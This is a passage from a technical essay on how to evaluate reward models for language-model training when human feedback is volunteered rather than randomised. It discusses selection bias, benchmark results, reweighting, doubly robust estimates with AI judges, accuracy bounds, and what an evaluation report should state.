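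The simulation is also simpler than the problem the method is meant to solve. Satisfied users were twice as likely to react as dissatisfied ones, and the researchers then hid or restored positive feedback at random until a chosen share was visible. Dissatisfied users never copy anything, so their chance of reacting doesn't affect the data. Every liked response had the same chance of a visible reaction, so the simulation leaves out the case in which people copy facts but not conversation.

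Wang and colleagues tested a version of ImplicitRM with fixed estimates of how likely users were to react. Its R-squared on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.65, compared with 0.79 for the full version. They take this as evidence that the likelihood varies between responses, but fixing the estimates at a wrong value could lower R-squared just as much even if the likelihood were the same for every response.

The experiment depends on a complete test set, which real logs lack. A developer with only copies as feedback would test the naive model on data with the same missing feedback as its training data, and the model would probably pass, as h4 does in the clinic data. Wang and colleagues don't report how the model scores on such a test. Their results show how much hidden satisfaction can damage a reward model, but not how much it would distort the model's evaluation.

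### The same reward models on different responses

A reward model's accuracy can also change when the raters and prompts stay the same. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in where their training pairs came from. Some pairs were on-policy, meaning that the responses came from the language model the researchers planned to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. The rest came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other language models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled all the data in place of human raters.

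| Training prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.732 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.616 | 0.754 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 | 0.314 |

(The last column measures how far apart a model's scores are for responses that Pythia is likely to write.)

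The model that scores best on one set of pairs scores worst on the other. On a mixed test set, the model trained only on on-policy pairs would beat the one trained only on UltraFeedback if more than 64% of the test pairs were on-policy.

The reversal comes entirely from which responses the reward models had to compare. Both columns of accuracy use the same prompts and the same simulated judge, so hidden differences between raters can't explain it. This problem is easier for a developer to handle than confounding, because she knows which language model wrote each response and can choose the test pairs accordingly.

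*RewardBench 2* reports a related effect in how reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A test set with responses from only one of these families would therefore favour some reward models over others.

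Scores also depend on how a benchmark obtains its wrong answers. For questions of fact, *RewardBench 2* uses some errors that language models made on their own and some that they made by following a hidden instruction to do so. The natural errors were harder for reward models to spot. *RewardBench 2* also drops about 30% of these questions because two language models disagreed about which response was the most accurate. This is a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but it removes some of the close calls. If reward models do worse on those, their accuracy on the remaining questions is higher than it would be on the full set.

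*CHARM* (2025) used five reward models to score many language models' responses to a fixed set of prompts, then compared each language model's average score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses. Some language models scored much higher than their ratings would justify. Their developers had trained all of them on preferences, so perhaps they had learned to write in a style that reward models rate more highly than people do.

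But the scores and the votes come from different prompts, and Arena's voters choose their own. A language model could look overrated because it does well on the fixed prompts and badly on the voters' prompts. *CHARM* gives a good reason to check accuracy separately for each language model's responses, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the reward models and how much from the voters.

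### Which accuracy predicts the results of training?

If a reward model's accuracy depends on the responses in the test, a developer might prefer the test that best predicts the model's performance in use. Across 113 reward models, the average score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling with 16 responses.

The researchers used reinforcement learning with 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and tested the resulting models on nine tasks. Tulu's average score before this training was 54.1.

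| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-N | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the Tulu family, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from another model, or other training prompts | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

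Among the nine models in the first row, the benchmark score barely predicts the final result. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The researchers report the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model, which may have evened out some of the differences. The benchmark did identify the three bad reward models.

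The reward model with the highest benchmark score (72.6) was also the best of the 17 at best-of-N sampling, but the language model trained with it scored only 54.5, barely above its starting score. Training with a reward model whose benchmark score was 41.4 produced a score of 56.4. The top-scoring reward model was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the language model being trained came from the Tulu family.

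This problem comes from measuring a reward model's performance on one distribution and using the model on another, not from confounding by a hidden rater trait. The benchmark's answer key comes from checks of correctness rather than from users who chose to vote, and the researchers knew each reward model's origin and training data. Randomly sampling the labels for the benchmark's responses would not fix the problem.

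Razin and colleagues trained Pythia with each of their five reward models, and with a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave all the responses similar scores. They compared how well accuracy on on-policy pairs and other measures predicted the gain in true reward (ArmoRM's score) after one pass through the training prompts.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in true reward |
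|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on on-policy pairs | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of reward variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, even when the test uses the right responses and the labels are complete and correct. It doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. The sixth model has perfect accuracy but was designed to make training slow, so it lowers both accuracy correlations. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. Among the other five, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the models in the same order, so their results can't show which of the two made the difference.

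The best reward model also depends on the language model it is used to train. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. No single reward model gave the largest gain in true reward for all of them.

A newer study from the same group asks whether every wrong ranking should count equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors in a reward model do no harm to training and that some even help. In the simplest case they analyse, training pushes each response up or down at the rate

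probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose that a language model writes a poor response 69% of the time (reward 0), a mediocre one 30% of the time (reward 0.5) and an excellent one 1% of the time (reward 1). The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes the model toward each of the better responses in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This push is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one. It is about twelve times as strong for the mediocre response because the model already writes that response much more often. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time.

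Now suppose that the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response 0 as well. The average reward falls to 0.01, and the excellent response is the only one that training still makes more likely. The mistake lowers the reward model's pairwise accuracy from 3 out of 3 to 2 out of 3, but it makes the reward model better for training.

Shang and colleagues use this theory to design versions of accuracy that penalise a wrong ranking according to the harm it would do in training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually correlated more strongly with the language model's performance after training than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was still weak in some cases.

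Their measures change how much each error counts, and computing them requires knowing which responses the language model is likely to write. The labels still come from the same people, so selection can bias these measures just as it biases ordinary accuracy.

### Calibration on random and volunteered feedback

A search found no study that scores the same reward model on feedback from randomly chosen users and on feedback from users who volunteered it, although one may exist. Researchers could use this comparison to measure how selection affects calibration.

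*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that researchers have paid little attention to the calibration of reward models in general. The paper varies the amount of error in the labels rather than how people come to give them. Using UltraFeedback and testing on examples from the first version of RewardBench, it found that more label noise reduced calibration error, probably because noisy labels make an overconfident reward model less confident. If so, better calibration needn't mean a better model, and the result isn't evidence about the effects of selection.

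The paper also warns against checking calibration with the probability that the reward model gave to the winning response, because the label then determines which probability is used. The mistake is easy to make because preference datasets usually record which response won. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every pair and right 80% of the time. It gives the winner a probability of 0.8 in four fifths of the pairs and 0.2 in the rest. Its ranking is right in all of the first group and none of the second, so a perfectly calibrated model appears to be off by 0.2 in both groups. The analyst has to use the probability of the response that the model favours, or of one chosen without looking at the label.

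The closest experiment to the missing comparison is still Jadidinejad and colleagues' test on ordinary and random music ratings. It measures how well recommendation models rank songs, not whether predicted probabilities are accurate.

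## How should a reward model be evaluated on non-randomised feedback?

A developer who runs her own chatbot can prevent much of the bias, because she decides what users see and whom she asks for a label. She should name the target distribution, randomise part of the data collection, log the probabilities she used, reweight the labels, check overlap, and bound the error that could remain. The order matters because reweighting can't make up for labels that had no chance of being collected.

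### Name the target distribution

Before collecting labels, the developer has to decide which prompts, users and responses matter for how she will use the reward model. If she will use it for reinforcement learning, she has to repeat the evaluation as the policy's outputs change.

She then draws a pool of response pairs at random from this distribution and keeps every pair, labelled or not. She can compare the labelled pairs with the whole pool to see which kinds of pair have too few labels.

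The evaluation target also includes whose opinions count. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard. This design shows how users in general would judge any pair. A company that only wants to know whether people like the answers to their own questions should instead leave each prompt with the person who wrote it and choose at random which people to ask.

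### Randomise a slice

Different random draws remove different biases, and each leaves something behind.

| What the developer randomises | Bias this removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which response a user sees | Users who choose long answers rate differently from users who choose short ones | Most users never rate |
| Which pairs go to raters | Raters see mostly confident pairs, or mostly uncertain ones | Raters skip the hard pairs |
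| Which users she asks | Volunteers differ from everyone else | Some people decline |

The random draws don't have to give every option the same chance. Corbin and colleagues propose unequal chances for their hospital software, which advises doctors against laboratory tests with predictable results. The software withholds 5% of these warnings at random, so those tests go ahead, and each one counts 20 times in the evaluation. If a doctor sees a warning and orders the test anyway, the analyst excludes the result, because the doctor's reasons may not be in the records. In their simulations, the weighted AUC matched the true AUC.

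A developer who sends raters mostly uncertain pairs could do the same by adding a random 5% of the confident ones. She should leave volunteered labels out of this calculation, since she doesn't know how likely a user was to volunteer.

### Log the probabilities

Netflix does this when it tests systems that choose which image or preview clip to show each member for a title. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that the ordinary logs are biased because the current system shows the images it ranks highest far more often than the rest. Netflix therefore picks among the candidate images at random for a small share of traffic, and its software records the probability of choosing that image when it appears.

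Suppose a series has four images, each shown with probability 0.25, and the random slice contains 1,000 viewings of the menu. In 250 of them, the random draw picks the image that a new system would have chosen, and 30 of those viewings lead to a play of the series. Each play counts as 1/0.25 = 4, so without launching the new system we can estimate its play rate as 30 × 4 / 1,000 = 12%.

A probability worked out months later is only an estimate, because the software or the set of images may have changed. In the experience of Kong and colleagues, logging the exact probabilities does more than anything else to make offline scores track live results. For preview clips, they estimated offline that two new systems would improve on the old one by 0.332% and 0.380%. Live tests measured the amount of streaming instead, which improved by 0.187% and 0.193%.

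The estimates put the three systems in the same order as the live test. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the orders would match by chance one time in six and the two new systems are almost tied in the live test. The paper doesn't compare these estimates with estimates from the ordinary logs, so the engineers' view that exact logging is important is a judgement, not an experimental result.

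Netflix also has an easier problem than a chatbot company, because it can see whether each member pressed play. A chatbot company has to log both the probability of showing a user a particular response and the probability of asking her to label it.

Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, also selects models with known probabilities. It usually gives every public language model the same chance of appearing in a comparison, but it shows new and leading models more often and weights the votes to correct for this. According to its policy, the scores remain unbiased whatever the probabilities are. The weights can correct for bias from how models are selected, but not for bias from who visits the website or who votes.

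### Reweight the labels

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 pairs, half from experts and half from lay users. The developer labels 20% of the experts' pairs and 80% of the lay users' pairs. As in the earlier example, experts agree with the reward model half the time and lay users 90% of the time.

| Rater | Pairs | Labels | Agreements | Weight | Weighted agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 500 | 100 | 50 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 250 |
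| Lay users | 500 | 400 | 360 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 450 |

The raw accuracy is 410/500 = 0.82, and the weighted accuracy is 700/1,000 = 0.70, which is correct. The developer repeats this calculation at each level of confidence to get the calibration curve. If chance had produced 110 expert labels instead of 100, the weights would total 1,050, and she should divide by that instead of 1,000.

Weighting has a price, because the result now depends heavily on 100 experts. Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

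effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 400 × 1.25²) = 320, so the 500 labels carry about as much information as 320 labels from a simple random sample. The standard error of the weighted accuracy is 0.026, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.75. The interval around the raw figure (0.79 to 0.85) is narrower but excludes the true accuracy.

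### What an AI judge can add

The developer can often get a more precise estimate with a doubly robust score like the one for patients. Let m be a model's guess of the probability that the rater agrees with the reward model. The estimate of accuracy is the average, over every pair in the pool, of

m + (S / propensity) × (G − m).

For an unlabelled pair, S is 0 and only the guess counts. For a labelled pair, the second term corrects the guess.

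Suppose the guess is 0.8 for every pair, which is too high for experts and too low for lay users. The average correction is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = −0.10, so the estimate is still 0.70 despite the poor guess. But if the developer also wrongly assumed that every pair had a 50% chance of being labelled, the correction would be +0.02 and the estimate would be 0.82, the same as the raw figure.

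The guesses could come from an AI judge, a language model that reads both responses and picks one. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a design in which the judge rates everything and people rate a random part of it. If N items have a judge's rating and each has a probability π of a human label, the human labels do the work of about

N / (1 + (1/π − 1) × (1 − R²))

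labels, where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. With 2,000 items and an R² of 0.7, 65 human labels do the work of 200. With an R² of 0, the developer needs all 200. However many items the judge rates, she needs at least 200 × (1 − R²) human labels.

The saving will usually be smaller for accuracy, because whether a rater agrees with a reward model on a given pair depends heavily on chance. In the example, even a judge that predicted the exact agreement rates of 0.5 and 0.9 would have an R² of only 0.19. The developer would then need about 165 human labels to get the precision that 200 would give without the judge.

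A judge therefore improves precision, but it can't reliably remove bias without human labels to correct it. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this in simulations where they knew the true average rating. When they simply averaged the judge's ratings, none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. The design partly explains this result, because they made most of the judge's ratings by adding errors to the ratings that counted as human. But real judges also make systematic errors. For instance, a judge built from the same language model as the reward model may favour the same responses and so overestimate agreement.

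Kim also assumes that the human ratings are the right standard. If raters reward flattery, a judge that predicts their ratings well will only help the developer measure more precisely how much raters like flattery.

### Check overlap

If the developer had labelled only 2% of the experts' pairs, she would have 10 expert labels, each with a weight of 50, and her 410 labels would be only as informative as 39 equally weighted ones. The weighted accuracy would still be right on average, but flipping one expert label would move it by 5 percentage points.

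With no expert labels, the calculation still runs and returns 0.90, the accuracy for lay users, without warning that half of the target is missing. The developer should count the labels for each topic, type of rater, level of confidence and language model that wrote the responses. If some kind of pair has no labels, she can collect some, or remove that kind from the target and report the change. Otherwise she is relying on the judge's predictions for those pairs, with no labels to correct them.

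Counting works only for recorded features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, and inferring the raters' aims from demographic data or past interactions. They also recommend deliberately varying features of the responses so that the data include combinations that rarely occur naturally, such as a complete but short answer.

### When the weights miss something

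A large effective sample doesn't mean that the bias has gone. Pan and Pan (2026) could check this in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* because they had complete data. They studied tests of whether a language model's answer depends on its chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Some researchers include only the problems that the model originally solved correctly. This selection causes an error with the same formula as the error in pairwise accuracy.

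Pan and Pan gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the language model GLM-5.3, then changed an intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model's new answer was right for the changed version. It was right for 50.7% of all the problems, but for 58.1% of the 515 that the model had originally solved.

Weighting the 515 problems by number of steps, a rough measure of difficulty, removed 23% of the gap with one version of the weights and 34% with another. The first version had an effective sample size of 472, so it lost little precision. Most of the bias remained under both versions, evidently because problems with the same number of steps differed in other ways that affected both results.

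The study covers one kind of task, and the gap was smaller for the three other models Pan and Pan tested (1.6 to 6.0 points). It also concerns selection by a model's success rather than by people's willingness to give labels. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much bias would remain in a reward model's accuracy after weighting, but it shows that adjusting for one sensible feature may not be nearly enough. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case whenever possible.

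Weighting also fails if people's opinions affect whether they give a label. In the earlier example, users respond more often when they disagree with the reward model. If nothing in the records distinguishes those users, every label gets the same weight, and the measured accuracy stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.75. Calculating the correct weights would require knowing the missing opinions.

A random slice of the feedback can be used to check whether weighting has worked on the rest of the data. In *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) used listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs to test models that predict which topics listeners like. In one test, weighting the training data cut the average squared error from 2.56 to 1.08, but the score for ranking rose only from 0.746 to 0.751. They needed the random ratings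 to find out that weighting greatly reduced the error but barely improved the ranking.

### Bound what is left

If nothing is known about the unlabelled pairs, the reward model might be wrong about all of them or right about all of them. With a share f of the pool labelled, the true accuracy of the pool lies between

f × observed accuracy and f × observed accuracy + (1 − f).

If half the pairs are labelled and the observed accuracy is 0.84, the bounds on accuracy over all pairs are 0.42 and 0.92. The gap between the bounds always equals the fraction of pairs without labels, so the bounds are almost useless when people volunteer labels on only 1% of conversations. They are much more useful for a random sample in which most people respond. If the developer asks about 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, gets 900 labels and finds an accuracy of 0.84, the bounds are 0.76 and 0.86. She may therefore do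 better to spend money on reminding the people she has already asked than on asking more people.

The evaluator can narrow the range of possible overall accuracy by assuming a limit on how much the reward model's accuracy differs between labelled and unlabelled pairs. If the difference is at most 0.10, the range with half the labels missing shrinks from 0.42–0.92 to 0.79–0.89. A reader who doubts the limit can work out how wrong it would have to be to change a decision. For example, overall accuracy would fall below 0.75 only if the reward model scored below 0.66 on the unlabelled pairs.

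Bounds are tighter for a comparison between two reward models, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose models A and B pick different winners in 200 of the 1,000 pairs, and raters label 180 of these, agreeing with A in 110 and with B in 70. A leads by 40 pairs, or 4 percentage points. The 20 missing labels could change this lead by at most 2 points either way, so A is better on these 1,000 pairs whatever those labels would have been. Generalising to the whole target population still involves sampling error.

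### Cost, worse answers and free text

Unlike volunteered labels, random ones aren't free, but the developer doesn't need many of them. With 1,000 random labels, an accuracy estimate of 0.75 has a 95% interval of ±0.027. In the earlier calculation using Meng's formula, a million volunteered labels gave an estimate only about as accurate as 400 random ones would. To compare two reward models, she doesn't need to label the pairs on which they agree.

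She can also label more items where the AI judge is less reliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where the judge's R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Labelling 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second gives the same precision as 200 labels, while a badly chosen split needs 195 labels to match it. But most of that saving comes from avoiding a bad split. In the cases Kim examined, the best split saved at most about 13% compared with labelling both groups at the same rate.

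Cost remains a serious objection when the developer needs to measure accuracy separately for each of many topics. Twenty topics at 1,000 labels each would take 20,000 labels, and lawyers or doctors would have to supply some of them.

Another objection to randomising is that some users get worse answers, but the harm can be small. If 1% of conversations get a random choice of response, and that choice satisfies 10 percentage points fewer users, overall satisfaction falls by 0.1 percentage points. The developer can also show the response she expects to be worse with a probability of 5% instead of 50%, although each rating of it then has a weight of 20 and the estimate becomes noisier. She shouldn't show users responses she believes are dangerous. Paid raters can judge those instead, and she should report the reward model's accuracy on them separately.

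The third objection is that nobody can calculate the probability that a particular free-text response would appear and be labelled. This is hardly a problem for new data, because the developer can select pairs at random and record each pair's probability of selection without modelling the text. When she randomises responses, she should choose at random between two chatbots and not rely on the probability of each exact text. If one language model gives every word of a 200-word response a probability 2% higher than another model does, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. With weights based on such ratios, a few responses could dominate the weighted average.

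The objection is much stronger for old feedback with no logged probabilities. Guerdan and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from raters' characteristics and a numerical summary of the text. In their simulation with conversations from the PRISM dataset, the weighted average was off by 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 points for the raw average.

A doubly robust estimate did better, with each weight learned in a single step rather than by dividing one uncertain estimate by another. It was off by 0.5 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, compared with 86% on another dataset, DICES. These results are promising, but the PRISM ratings treated as human came from GPT-5. The method also assumes that the recorded features of raters and texts capture every relevant difference between the labelled data and the target. Hidden aims, like those of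 the programmers and students, would violate this assumption.

### What an evaluation report should state

- The target distribution: whose prompts, whose opinions, and which language models' responses.
- What the developer randomised, and how users or raters made the remaining choices.
- The lowest and highest probability of a label, and whether she logged these probabilities or estimated them.
- The raw and weighted accuracy, and the weighted calibration curve.
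- The number of labels, the effective number, and the share of people asked who responded.
- Which AI judge she used, if any, its R², and the result without it.
- Any kinds of pair with no labels, and the bounds on accuracy with and without a limit on how much the unlabelled pairs differ.
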